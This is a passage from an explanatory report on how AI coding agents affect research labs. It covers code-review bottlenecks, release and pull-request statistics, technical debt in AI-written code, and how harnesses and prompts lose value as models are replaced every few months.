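A colleague then reviews the code before it joins the shared codebase, and the experiment waits for chips. Researchers run small experiments first because they cost less, but a method that works on a small model can fail on a large one. Anthropic, for example, gave agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between weak supervision and training on correct answers. The agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of computing power, but their result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

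If the idea still works in the larger experiments, the researcher analyses the results with an agent's help and argues for including the change in the main training run. That run uses a large share of the lab's chips, and the lab learns how good the new model is only once the run is far along.

When researchers can write code in an afternoon instead of two weeks, they all need reviewers and chips sooner. Unless review capacity and computing power also grow, they will spend much of the saved time waiting.

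### How gains shrink between code and release

No lab has published how much faster each of these steps has become. Ordinary software development goes through similar stages, and Demirer and colleagues measured the effect of AI tools at six of them. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from one year earlier, because developers in the same year might have been using AI privately. They compared the pair's weekly activity for 30 weeks after adoption.

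The table gives the increases in weeks 21 to 30. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a packaged version of the software for people to use.

| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
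| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured | 30% |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. This comparison slightly exaggerates the difference because the releases figure excludes autonomous agents, which cannot release software themselves. Excluding agents, commits rose by 145%.

To explain the pattern, Demirer and colleagues use a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with new human effort. If the previous stage delivers A times as much as before and people put in the same effort, the output of the next stage grows by a factor of

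G = (θ·A^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is how strongly a stage depends on what it receives, and σ is how easily extra material can replace human effort. The autocomplete figures fit best when θ is about 0.75 and σ about 0.25, which makes ρ −3. With σ this low, more code is a poor substitute for the people who check and assemble it. As A grows without limit, A^−3 shrinks to zero and G approaches 0.25^(−1/3), or about 1.6, so even unlimited code would raise the next stage's output by only about 60%.

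Five such stages follow the writing of code. Applying the formula to each in turn gives an increase in releases of about 9% from autocomplete's 3.3-fold increase in code, and of less than 10% from an unlimited supply of code. The human stages do not speed up, so they limit the overall gain, as in Amdahl's law.

The model is simple, and Demirer and colleagues do not claim it describes how software is really made. It assumes that people keep dividing their effort as before, although a developer who writes code faster can spend more time on reviews. Interactive agents also did better than the model predicts at every stage between code and releases, probably because they help with those stages too. In this model, a tool that helps a little with a late step can raise final output more than one that helps a lot with an early step.

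The 30% figure is uncertain. The study covers only public projects, and it could measure releases only for developers who had published one in the weeks before adoption. Of the roughly 17,300 people who adopted Claude Code, 2,800 met that condition. Their releases rose by 29%, but releases hardly rose for people who adopted GitHub's interactive agent or OpenAI's Codex. The effect was still growing over the 30 weeks, so a longer study might find a larger one. Counting releases also gives a version with ten new features the same weight as a version with one small fix.

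Demirer and colleagues checked whether developers adopt tools just before busy periods. Developers who took up Docker, a programming tool without AI, then made 23% more commits. Some of that increase may be a real benefit of Docker, so busy periods probably explain only a small part of the gain from AI.

Releasing more software doesn't always create more value. By April 2026 about 100,000 new iPhone apps appeared each month, compared with between 30,000 and 50,000 before the surge, but the total number of ratings users left on each month's new apps stayed roughly the same. The new apps may have been worse, or people may have had no more attention to give. A lab could have the same problem if agents ran many more experiments than its researchers had time to think about.

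### The queue for code review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, by Hao He and colleagues, gives the best account of what happens to code review. It covers the company that set out to double its output, measured in merged pull requests. The chief technology officer announced the target in June 2025 and gave engineers twelve months to reach it. The company put no limit on spending on AI tools, so its results are probably better than most companies could expect.

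Hao He and colleagues studied records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's monthly output before and after the developer started using AI, and corrected for company-wide trends using colleagues whose AI use had not changed. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

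Part of that rise would have happened anyway. The main estimate of AI's effect is 1.46x, but two stricter methods put the average effect after adoption at only 14% to 18%, and neither figure is statistically significant by the usual standard. These methods probably understate an effect that grows with use. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the developers didn't meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, although longer code is not necessarily more useful.

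The number of pull requests at the company rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, partly because the company had more developers, but the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level. On average, each reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests to review.

The company mostly shifted the extra review work to AI. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automatic AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 a year later, so the number with no human reviewer rose about ninefold, from about 11 to about 99.

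The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer also fell, from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but the number they approved without comment doubled.

The company kept up because more of its code skipped careful human review, which had not become faster. At the worst point in 2025, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests took at least 66 hours from first commit to merge. The delay then shrank. But for pull requests that received a real human review, the same measure rose from about 63 hours to 114 and was still around 73 in 2026.

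The records don't show a collapse in quality. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which Hao He and colleagues describe as essentially flat, and the share that undid earlier changes fell slightly. But the merge rate could also stay high because reviewers are lenient, and growth in the total number of pull requests lowers the share that are reversals. Neither measure would reflect defects that nobody had noticed yet.

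Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (March 2026) reports that the company's code output per engineer had tripled in a year and that review had become a bottleneck, so many pull requests were only skimmed. The company now sends a team of agents to look for bugs in nearly every pull request, and the share receiving substantive comments has risen from 16% to 54%. A person still has to approve each change.

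An automatic review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average. At that price, reviewing all 44 pull requests that the average developer at Hao He's company wrote in April would cost $660 to $1,100. The company spent $856 per developer on Claude Code that month, so thorough automatic checking can cost about as much as writing the code.

Anthropic also ran its reviewer on old code and found that automatic review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service. These were hard cases, because engineers had already missed them. But the test covers only bugs that caused a visible failure. A mistake in training code may make the model slightly worse, or make a bad idea look good in an experiment, without crashing anything. Anthropic sells the reviewer, and no outsider has repeated the test.

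Other AI developers have kept more human review than the company Hao He studied. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers repositories from 224 organisations, including 179 prominent AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI, the same as in early 2024. The review rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. Among "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, the rate fell below 30%. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per line on all kinds of code. Labs may review their private training code differently.

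### More experiments per researcher

Code that passes review still has to be run, which takes computing power. OpenAI ran a record number of experiments per researcher in August, as its researchers were using Codex more. But its computing power had also grown, so it's unclear from the record how much agents contributed. If each researcher had twice as many chips and ran twice as many experiments, the chips alone could account for the increase.

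Dividing the number of experiments by the computing power they used would help, but the result would still be hard to interpret, because researchers with agents may run many small tests where they used to run one large one, or fill idle chips overnight with experiments of little value. A lab would also need to know how many experiments changed what it did next.

Before June, OpenAI's agents worked less than its research staff did, but by mid-August they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day the staff worked. OpenAI doesn't expect the pace of research to rise as fast as the agents' working time.

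Falling demand for human technical support is a clearer sign that one queue has become shorter. Researchers now post fewer requests in one of OpenAI's main internal help channels, and the company knows of no other human-staffed channel where those requests have gone. Attendance at its office hours has also fallen. This evidence is indirect, since OpenAI counts questions rather than hours saved.

### Redesigning the workflow

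In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer told Eastwood that companies still use workflows from before AI. He recommends using smaller teams, which need less coordination, moving people to the late stages where work piles up, and using AI to cut the red tape around approvals. His study didn't test these changes, but the advice is a reasonable inference from where the gains disappeared.

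Smaller changes are easier to review. Anthropic's reviewer finds an average of 7.5 issues in pull requests of more than 1,000 lines and 0.5 in those under 50 lines. That is at least 10 issues per 1,000 lines in the small ones and fewer than 7.5 in the large ones. Either small changes contain more mistakes per line or the reviewer examines them more closely. A person is also more likely to read 50 lines properly than 1,000. At the company with the doubling target, however, pull requests got larger.

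Automatic checks work best before a person sees the code. If the agent first fixes whatever the tests and the automatic reviewer find, the human reviewer can concentrate on whether the experiment measures what the researcher wants to know.

Removing a hand-off between people can save more time than speeding up their work. As an invented example, suppose a change needs five hours of work from four people and waits one eight-hour working day at each of the three hand-offs between them, so it takes about 3.6 working days. If agents did all the work ten times faster, the change would still take about 3.1 days. Removing one hand-off without speeding up the work would cut the total to about 2.6 days. A researcher who can fix a cluster problem with an agent, instead of passing it to someone else, removes such a hand-off.

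A lab also needs new rules on who approves what. Late in Hao He's study, the company began letting some pull requests through after automatic review and approval. Hao He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes may skip human approval, set targets for how much code people review and how closely, and track the code that nobody reads any more. A lab might automatically approve a script that draws charts but require two people to approve any change to the main training run.

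Without such rules, the workload determines how carefully people review changes. If 300 changes arrive each week and reviewers can read 200 properly, the backlog grows by 100 a week until people write less or read less carefully. The reviewers who approved twice as many pull requests without comment had in effect changed the rules on their own.

### Compute and the length of a training run

Reorganising can shorten a lab's wait for a reviewer or a specialist and help it share out its chips better, but it can't add chips or remove the wait for a model to finish training. Anthropic notes that running an experiment now takes almost no human time but still uses compute. OpenAI expects compute to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

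A made-up timeline for one improvement shows the difference.

| Step | Weeks before agents | Weeks with agents | Weeks after the lab reorganises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the idea | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Designing the test | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Writing the code | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Code review | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Experiments | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Analysis | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Main training run | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 23 | 20.5 | 18 |

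Agents write the code six times as fast, but the whole process becomes only 1.12 times as fast, partly because the review queue doubles. Reorganising raises the speedup to 1.28x. Experiments take a week less because better checks catch broken code before it uses any chips. The work before the main run takes 11 weeks without agents, 8.5 with them and 6 after the reorganisation, a speedup of 1.8x. The whole process speeds up by only 1.28x because it also includes the 12-week main run, which no change to the review process would shorten.

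The timeline covers a single improvement, but a lab works on many at once. A long training run delays every improvement in it but does not limit how many it can include. If faster coding and review let researchers prepare twice as many good changes for each run, the lab could make more progress per run even if each run took as long as before.

Computing power for experiments limits the number of improvements. Suppose a lab has enough chips for 100 experiments a month, and one in ten leads to an improvement. It gets ten improvements a month, whether the code for each experiment took a week or an hour. Faster coding helps such a lab only if some chips were idle, or if researchers use the saved time to choose better experiments or design ones that need less computing power.

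## Does AI-written code slow research down later?

A lab keeps fixing, extending and debugging some of its code long after the first experiment has run. *Technical debt* is the future work created by code that was quick to write but is hard to understand or change. Ward Cunningham introduced the metaphor in 1992. The time a team saves by taking a shortcut is like a loan, and the extra time the shortcut adds to later changes is like interest.

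Extra maintenance can cost more than an AI agent saves by writing the code. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, cite an analysis by Barry Boehm that puts maintenance at about 70% of the total cost of software. If writing made up the other 30%, an agent that halved the cost of writing would save 15% of the total, and a rise of about 21% in maintenance costs would cancel that saving.

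### Why research code is a special case

Much research code never needs maintenance. Researchers often delete or forget a script after one experiment, so even a messy one doesn't slow later work.

A bug in the script is more serious, because a faulty experiment still produces a number. If a script skips every training example it can't read, the model trains on less data than the researcher thinks, and the lab may drop a good idea because of the result. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) ran automatic checkers on about 302,600 AI-written commits on GitHub. The most common problem was code that catches errors too broadly, which can hide failures. They found more than 41,000 cases, including one in which Claude Code had written a routine that ignored any failure to load a file.

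A lab also has a few shared codebases, such as the one that trains its main models, which many people change over several years. A shortcut there slows everyone who later works on that part, so technical debt in these codebases could slow a whole research programme.

### Open-source projects that adopted Cursor

No lab has published data on technical debt in its training code. The most detailed evidence comes from open-source projects. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2025) identified 806 GitHub projects that had added a settings file for Cursor and treated the file's date as the adoption date. Most of these dates fell between August 2024 and March 2025. They compared these projects with 1,380 others that never added the file but had the same main programming language and a similar history of activity.

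They then used a method called difference-in-differences. If output rose by 40% in the projects that adopted Cursor and by 10% in the comparison projects over the same months (both figures are invented), they would attribute roughly the difference to Cursor. This assumes that both groups would have changed in the same way without Cursor, which is plausible because their trends were similar before adoption.

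In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as expected and made 55% more commits. Both gains were gone after two months. Averaged over the whole period after adoption, lines added rose by 29%, with no clear change in commits. Warnings from an automatic code checker rose by 30% and code complexity, a score for how hard code is to follow, rose by 42%, and neither came back down.

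Most of the extra warnings came from having more code. Among projects of similar size and growth, Cursor had no clear effect on warnings, but it still raised complexity by about 9%.

The study's estimates suggest that technical debt alone did not wipe out the speedup. In its statistical model, a 1% rise in complexity leads to about 0.7% fewer lines added the next month. A 42% rise would therefore cut output by about 22%, while adopting Cursor multiplied output by about 2.8. Complexity would have to reach more than four times its old level to cancel that gain. He and colleagues suspect that many developers also became frustrated with Cursor and stopped using it. Output stayed higher in months when developers were still editing their Cursor settings, though those may simply have been busy months.

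The typical project in the study had three contributors, who could drop a tool whenever they liked. The data end in August 2025, so the models studied are far behind those in use now.

### Newer agents

Autonomous agents have produced a similar pattern. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) applied the same method to projects that adopted agents, with data up to November 2025. Where agents were the project's first visible AI tool, commits rose by 36% and complexity by 35%. Projects that already used AI code editors gained almost no speed from agents, but their complexity rose by 43%. Labs resemble the second group, since their staff used AI before they had agents. However, complexity in that group had begun to rise two months before the first agent arrived, so agents probably didn't cause all of the increase.

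The increase also varies with how a team sets up its agents. In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) checked the same projects for files that tell agents about the project's rules and coding standards. Among projects whose first AI tool was an agent, complexity rose by 53% in those without such files and by 27% in those with them. The files take little effort to write, but they may not be the cause of the difference, because careful teams may be more likely to write them and may also use better models. The three studies share authors and the last two share data, so they support one another less than studies by three separate teams would.

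Laboratory tests show that AI-written code can deteriorate when nobody tidies it up. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 36 programming problems in stages. At each stage, an agent added features to its own earlier code without seeing its previous conversation or the tests. In 77% of runs, more of the program's complexity became concentrated in a few overgrown functions. The average cost of a stage more than doubled from the first to the last, although some of that increase would happen with clean code too, because a longer program takes longer to read. Telling agents to write cleaner code improved the code they started with but did not slow its decline.

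Better models do not always write tidier code. The average share of complexity in overgrown functions fell from 73% with GPT-5.2 Codex to 49% with GPT-5.5, but rose from 70% with Claude Opus 4.5 to 76% with Opus 4.7. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

### Evidence that AI code lasts

In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026), Xia and Miller followed lines of code in 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026 and found no clear difference in how long human and agent lines lasted. If agents' code were much worse, people would presumably have to rewrite it sooner. But agents' lines needed corrections, mostly bug fixes, at a 49% higher rate than human lines, and people made more than half of those bug fixes.

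Rahman and colleagues tested how much such results depend on the method. Code from agents that people supervised, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to last longer than human code. For Devin, a more autonomous agent, they detected no difference within the same projects. When they repeated Xia and Miller's analysis on their own data, the result on corrections changed with how they classified the reasons for each edit. Survival is also an ambiguous sign of quality, because people may leave code alone when they are afraid to touch it.

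In *Echoes of AI* (2025), a randomised trial, programmers working without AI extended code that other people had written earlier, either with or without AI. There was no clear difference in how long the two groups took. The trial tested AI assistants from before agents wrote whole features, but it directly measured the time later changes took, while code warnings and complexity scores are only indirect evidence of it.

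### Losing track of how the code works

Tidy code can still cause trouble if nobody understands it. In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026), Storey argues that people who write code from scratch, even messy code, learn at least part of how it works, while someone who accepts an agent's code may not. Researchers call this missing knowledge cognitive debt or comprehension debt.

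In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026), 35 students, academics and developers each wrote one short program by hand and another with an AI chatbot, then looked for errors the experimenters had planted in both. On average, they searched the code they had written by hand 20% faster and found 11% more of the errors. The chatbot saved them time on the writing, but those who relied on it heavily and engaged little with the task understood the code significantly less well.

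The programs were tiny, the model was weak, and the participants looked for errors in the same session. The gap could be larger in a codebase that no one can read in full. It could also shrink over time, since people forget their own code too. Oertel and colleagues also describe a study of 54 students who built a website. Those who used an agent could answer fewer questions about their code than those who used a chatbot.

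*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), which draws on practitioners' accounts, notes that missing knowledge can go unnoticed as long as the tests pass. A developer in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) said that when the team can't understand a bug, they let AI analyse and fix it, then rerun the old tests. This keeps the software working but makes the team more dependent on AI. One Anthropic employee described days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why".

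A company might accept code that nobody understands for an internal website, if agents can always repair it. Such code is riskier in research, where somebody has to know what an experiment measured to interpret the result.

### Using AI to repair old code

AI can also reduce technical debt. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of API errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. At about 250 working days a year, that is a little over one day per fix, which is believable for someone repairing unfamiliar code. But Anthropic lists this among the work that people would not otherwise have done, so the fixes did not save the company four years of labour. The errors were also easy to count, unlike those in a training script that runs normally but gives wrong results.

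Many Anthropic staff believe that Claude's code was worse than the company's human-written code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though some disagree. Anthropic expects it to be better within a year. If so, labs may have passed the period when AI code added the most technical debt. But these claims and the report of 800 fixes come from the company that sells Claude, and it has published no measurements of how easy Claude's code is to change.

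Outside evidence on repairs is mixed. The AI-written commits that Liu and colleagues studied removed about 440,000 code smells (signs of poor maintainability) and added about 433,000. But they added more correctness and security problems than they removed. Of the problems AI introduced, 22.7% remained in the latest version of the code. That share was about the same for problems under three months old and over nine months old, which suggests people fix most problems early or not at all.

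### When the saving runs out

Suppose a team builds a data pipeline with an agent in four weeks instead of ten, which saves six person-weeks. The agent's version then needs half a week more upkeep each month than a hand-written one would. After n months the net saving is 6 − 0.5n weeks, which reaches zero after a year. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

| Months in use | Net saving with 0.5 weeks of extra upkeep a month | Net saving with 0.25 weeks of extra upkeep a month |
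|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 weeks | 5.75 weeks |
| 12 | 0 | 3 weeks |
| 24 | −6 weeks | 0 |
| 36 | −12 weeks | −3 weeks |

The upkeep hardly matters for a script that lasts a month, but on a training codebase that lasts three years, the team loses time overall even if better agents halve the upkeep. The table gives equal weight to a week saved now and a week lost next year, though a lab racing its rivals may prefer to save the week now.

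A team that keeps using agents also keeps saving time. If it saves two weeks every month, and each month's new code adds 0.1 weeks of upkeep to every later month, upkeep cancels the monthly saving in month 21 and has used up all the earlier savings by month 41. But if the team deletes or replaces code after a year, upkeep never exceeds 1.2 weeks a month, and the team still saves at least 0.8 weeks a month.

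### What a lab would have to measure

A lab could start by using its commit history to measure how much of the agents' code is still in use after six or twelve months, with separate figures for the shared training codebase and researchers' scripts. The work of Rahman and colleagues suggests that the lab should decide how to count before it looks at the results.

Next, the lab would have to compare upkeep. Engineers probably give agents the easier modules, so the lab should choose at random whether a person or an agent writes each new one. Six months later, it could ask someone who worked on neither kind to make a similar change to a module of each, and record the hours and computing power each change takes. Planting errors in the code, as Oertel and colleagues did, would show how well the team still understands it.

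Silent bugs need a separate check. The lab could pick past experiments at random, some coded by people and some by agents, and have someone else write the code again from the description alone. If the new code leads to a different conclusion more often for the agents' experiments, faster coding is leading the lab to worse decisions, even if the code takes little time to maintain.

Finally, the lab could test every new model on the same set of old repair jobs. If each model finishes them in half the time the previous one took, the lab may do better to leave some of its technical debt for the next model.

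## What happens to workflow investments when models are replaced every few months?

Code usually still runs when a lab changes its AI model, but the prompts, harnesses and habits that staff built around the old model may become less useful, because many of them made up for that model's particular weaknesses. If labs replace their models before this work has saved as much effort as it took, they have to repeat part of the integration work with every release.

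### How often labs replace their models

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023, and no later model has led for 100 days. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks.

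Across all companies, a model typically holds the lead for seven weeks, but a lab that uses its own model has nothing to rebuild when a rival overtakes it. Epoch AI also counts any gain in the score, however small, as a change of lead. For example, GPT-5 lost the lead after 61 days to GPT-5 Pro, from the same company, by 150.0 to 150.5, a difference much smaller than the uncertainty in either score.

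Release dates in Epoch AI's data give a better idea of turnover inside one lab. Anthropic released five successors to Claude Opus 4 in about a year from May 2025, with a median gap of 73 days. OpenAI released five successors to GPT-5 between August 2025 and April 2026, counting one specialised for coding, with a median gap of 49 days. Labs' own staff get models earlier, so these dates only approximate the turnover they experience.

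Customers can keep using one model for longer than a few months. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) lists the dates when AI companies shut down old models. Anthropic shut down Opus 4 in June 2026, almost 13 months after its release, so a customer could have skipped every version in between. Skipping releases saves the work of adapting to them, but the customer spends a year with an increasingly outdated model.

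### Harness parts that newer models made unnecessary

An engineer at Anthropic built a harness for agents that write whole applications over several hours. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to stop work too early as it neared what it took to be the limit of its context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. The harness therefore periodically cleared the window and started a fresh agent with notes from the previous one, which made each run slower and more complicated. Opus 4.5, released eight weeks later, mostly did not stop early, so the engineer removed the resets. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) calls the resets "dead weight" and warns that such leftovers can limit a newer model's performance.

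The harness also made the agent build one feature at a time, and a second agent tested each feature. Ten weeks later, with Opus 4.6, the engineer dropped this structure, and the first agent worked coherently for over two hours without it. The testing agent now ran only at the end. It still caught missing features in the hardest parts of an application, but it wasted time on tasks that Opus 4.6 could do reliably alone.

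Finding out what to remove also takes work. The engineer first made deep cuts to the harness and could not reproduce its earlier results, then started again and removed one part at a time. A run with the simplified harness took about four hours and cost $124. At that rate, testing the removal of each of five parts three times would take 60 hours and cost $1,860, plus the engineer's time to judge the applications.

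Changing a harness can also introduce bugs. A bug in Claude Code's context management got past human and automated reviewers and several kinds of tests, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

The largest reported cut came in July 2026. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request, for Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and similar models. It saw "no measurable loss" on its coding evaluations. The old prompt told Claude to write no comments in code by default, because earlier models often wrote incorrect ones. The new prompt tells it to match the surrounding code.

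This is good evidence that much of the prompt no longer improved ordinary coding, but weaker evidence about rare accidents. Anthropic wrote some of its strictest guidance to prevent worst cases such as deleted files, and a coding evaluation may contain too few of these situations to show a difference. The company also benefits if customers believe each new model needs less setup.

### Prompts that broke after an upgrade

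Some prompts stop working properly with a new model, even one that is better overall. Tursio, a company that sells software for searching business databases, built its product on GPT-4-32k in 2023 and had to switch when OpenAI retired that model. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) reports that the old prompts passed 100% of the company's tests with GPT-4-32k, 98% with GPT-4.1 and 97.3% with GPT-4.5-preview. GPT-4.1 followed instructions more literally and inferred less, so it sometimes failed to sort results by date for questions about "the last three months". New prompts with explicit rules and more examples brought the score back to 100%.

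Tursio's first migration to a new model took a couple of months, but later ones took a couple of weeks because the company had kept a set of test questions. OpenAI also forced the company to move faster, giving it a year's notice before retiring GPT-4-32k but only three months for GPT-4.5-preview.

Tursio solved its problem with more rules and examples, whereas Anthropic a year later advised removing them. The two cases involve different models and tasks, but a team that wrote its prompts for one model could not have guessed whether the next would work better with more rules and examples or with fewer.

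Elaborate prompts may break more easily than simple ones when a model is replaced. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined six families of models that judge whether a document answers a search query. It counted the cases in which a newer version lost an ability the older one had. Nearly all the families had many more of these losses with a prompt that made the model work through a detailed rubric than with a simpler prompt. The losses became less frequent as a model family matured.

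Kim's study covers many more applications in less detail. It matched 5,139 code changes on GitHub to official model retirements, and estimated that developers made 82% of real migrations only after the old model had shut down. The median change added 6 lines in applications that only sent prompts, 63 in agents and 693 in applications with a fine-tuned model, one that a team had trained further on its own data. The 693-line figure comes from only 62 cases.

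Those changes were mostly small because developers only replaced the old model's name with the new one's. Only 4.5% of the commit messages mentioned any evaluation or regression tests, so most developers probably never checked whether the new model did the job as well. The figures measure the work needed to keep an application running, which is less than the work needed to get the full benefit from a new model. Most of these projects also had little in common with a frontier lab, which decides for itself when to switch off an old model.

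### What survives

The table ranks what a team builds by how well it survives a change of model. The ranking is rough and is based on the cases above and the earlier comparisons of tools, because the available studies do not measure how fast each item loses value.

| What the team builds | How well it survives | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tests with known right answers | Well | They check the result, whichever model produced it |
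| Access, permissions and sandboxes | Well | Systems need protecting from any model, and stronger ones may need tighter limits |
| Notes on quirks of the codebase | Well | A new model cannot guess facts that nobody wrote down |
| General tools, such as a command line | Well | Newer models tend to use them better |
| Team rules on delegation and review | Partly | Responsibilities stay the same, but different tasks need checking |
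| Personal habits | Partly | Explaining a task clearly still helps, while knowledge of a model's weak spots goes out of date |
| Detailed prompts and worked examples | Poorly | New models interpret them differently or no longer need them |
| Harness parts that work around a weakness | Poorly | The weakness may disappear |
| Fine-tuned models | Hardly at all | The training belongs to the old model, though the team can reuse the data |

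Some investments become more valuable when the model changes. Anthropic tested several models on BrowseComp, a benchmark of finding information on the web, and let each summarise its earlier work when its context filled up. Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% regardless of how much room it had for this. With the same setup, Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 84%. The models themselves had improved, so the summaries don't explain the whole rise, but Anthropic also found that newer models were better at choosing what to remember.

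A custom harness can still be very useful while it lasts. Osmani writes in *Agent Harness Engineering* that one team moved a coding agent from the top 30 to the top 5 of a benchmark ranking by changing only the harness. He also notes that companies train their models to work with a particular harness. A frontier lab can therefore train its next model to fit the harness its staff already use, which its customers can't do.

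### When a harness pays for itself

Suppose a harness saves b person-weeks of work each week when it is new, and this saving shrinks at a constant rate d. After t weeks it saves b·e^(−dt) a week. Adding up all future weeks gives

total saving = b/d

The harness is worth building if the total saving, b/d, is greater than its cost. The decay rate d is easier to picture as a half-life of h weeks, the time in which the weekly saving falls by half. Then d = 0.693/h, and the total saving is about 1.44·b·h.

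The table applies this to an invented harness that costs 20 person-weeks to build and at first saves one person-week per week.

| Half-life of the saving | Total saved (person-weeks) | Net gain or loss (person-weeks) | Time to recover the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 weeks | 11.5 | −8.5 | never |
| 12 weeks | 17.3 | −2.7 | never |
| 26 weeks | 37.5 | +17.5 | 29 weeks |
| 52 weeks | 75.0 | +55.0 | 23 weeks |

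The team breaks even at a half-life of about 14 weeks. In practice, the saving would fall in steps, each time a new model arrives. With a release every seven weeks, each release removes a third of the remaining saving if the half-life is 12 weeks, and about a sixth if it is 26 weeks.

Repairs can make an investment worthwhile when it would otherwise take more time than it saved. If two person-weeks of retuning after each release restored the full saving, the harness would save five person-weeks net in every seven-week period and make up for the time spent building it after 28 weeks. Retuning takes less time when the team has kept good tests, as Tursio did.

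The number of users matters as much as the half-life. If 100 researchers share a harness and each saves only one hour in a 40-hour week, together they save 2.5 person-weeks a week. Even with a 12-week half-life, the total is about 43 person-weeks, more than twice the time needed to build the harness. A large lab can therefore justify harnesses that would take too much of a small team's time, while a researcher building a private one for a single project has to be more careful. Agents that write the harness code also reduce the build time, so a harness can break even with a shorter half-life.

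### Waiting for the next model

Developers may do better to postpone building a harness even when it is worth building. Anthropic's engineer points out that if they wait, the problem sometimes goes away with the next model. Economists use the term "value of waiting" for the gain from postponing a decision until more is known.

Suppose the same harness keeps saving one person-week per week until a major new model arrives in seven weeks. There is a 50% chance that the new model makes the harness unnecessary; otherwise, the harness stays useful for another 52 weeks. If the team builds it now, the expected saving is 7 + 0.5 × 52 = 33 person-weeks, or 13 after subtracting the 20 needed to build it. If the team waits and builds it only if the new model still needs it, the expected net gain is 0.5 × (52 − 20) = 16 person-weeks. Building now is worthwhile, but waiting is better by three person-weeks.

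In general, with w weeks until the release, a probability p that it makes the harness unnecessary, and a cost C, the team should build now if

b·w > p·C

The left side is what the team gives up by waiting, and the right side is the expected cost of building something it won't need. Here they are 7 and 10.

A team that always waited for the next model would never build anything. If every release carried the same risk p of making the harness obsolete, the harness would last for 1/p releases on average and save b·w/p, so building now would be worthwhile whenever the harness was expected to break even. Waiting has a separate value when the next release is riskier than later ones, for instance because the lab expects an unusually large improvement, which the lab's own staff are best placed to know.

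### Theories of learning under rapid change

Economists studied this problem with machines long before AI agents existed. *Learning by Doing and the Choice of Technology* (Jovanovic and Nyarko, 1996) models someone who gets more productive with a technology by using it, up to a limit. To keep getting more productive, this person has to switch to better technologies, but some expertise is lost with each switch, and more is lost when the technological leap is larger.

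Suppose a team gets 90% of what its current model can offer, so its output is 0.9. A new model can do 25% more, but the team keeps only 70% of its expertise, so at first it gets 63% of the new model's potential. Output falls to 1.25 × 0.63 = 0.79. If the team regains its expertise steadily over ten weeks, it needs more than three weeks to get back to 0.9 and ends at about 1.13. With a smaller improvement of 10% and 95% of its expertise intact, the team starts at 0.94 and has no dip at all. (All these numbers are invented.)

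An expert can stay with an old technology to avoid the temporary drop in productivity that comes with switching. Jovanovic and Nyarko show that a less skilled rival, who has less to lose, may keep switching and eventually overtake the expert. In the same way, a new colleague who starts with the latest model's default settings could overtake a researcher who has spent months perfecting a harness.

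Greenwood and Yorukoglu (1997), in *1974*, add the speed of technical change. They use the idea to explain why American productivity growth slowed around 1974, just as firms began investing heavily in information technology. In their model, a plant with new machines reaches a fraction μ of its potential, and μ changes from one period to the next according to

μ_next = (1 − κ)·μ + θ·(1 − μ)·e^ν

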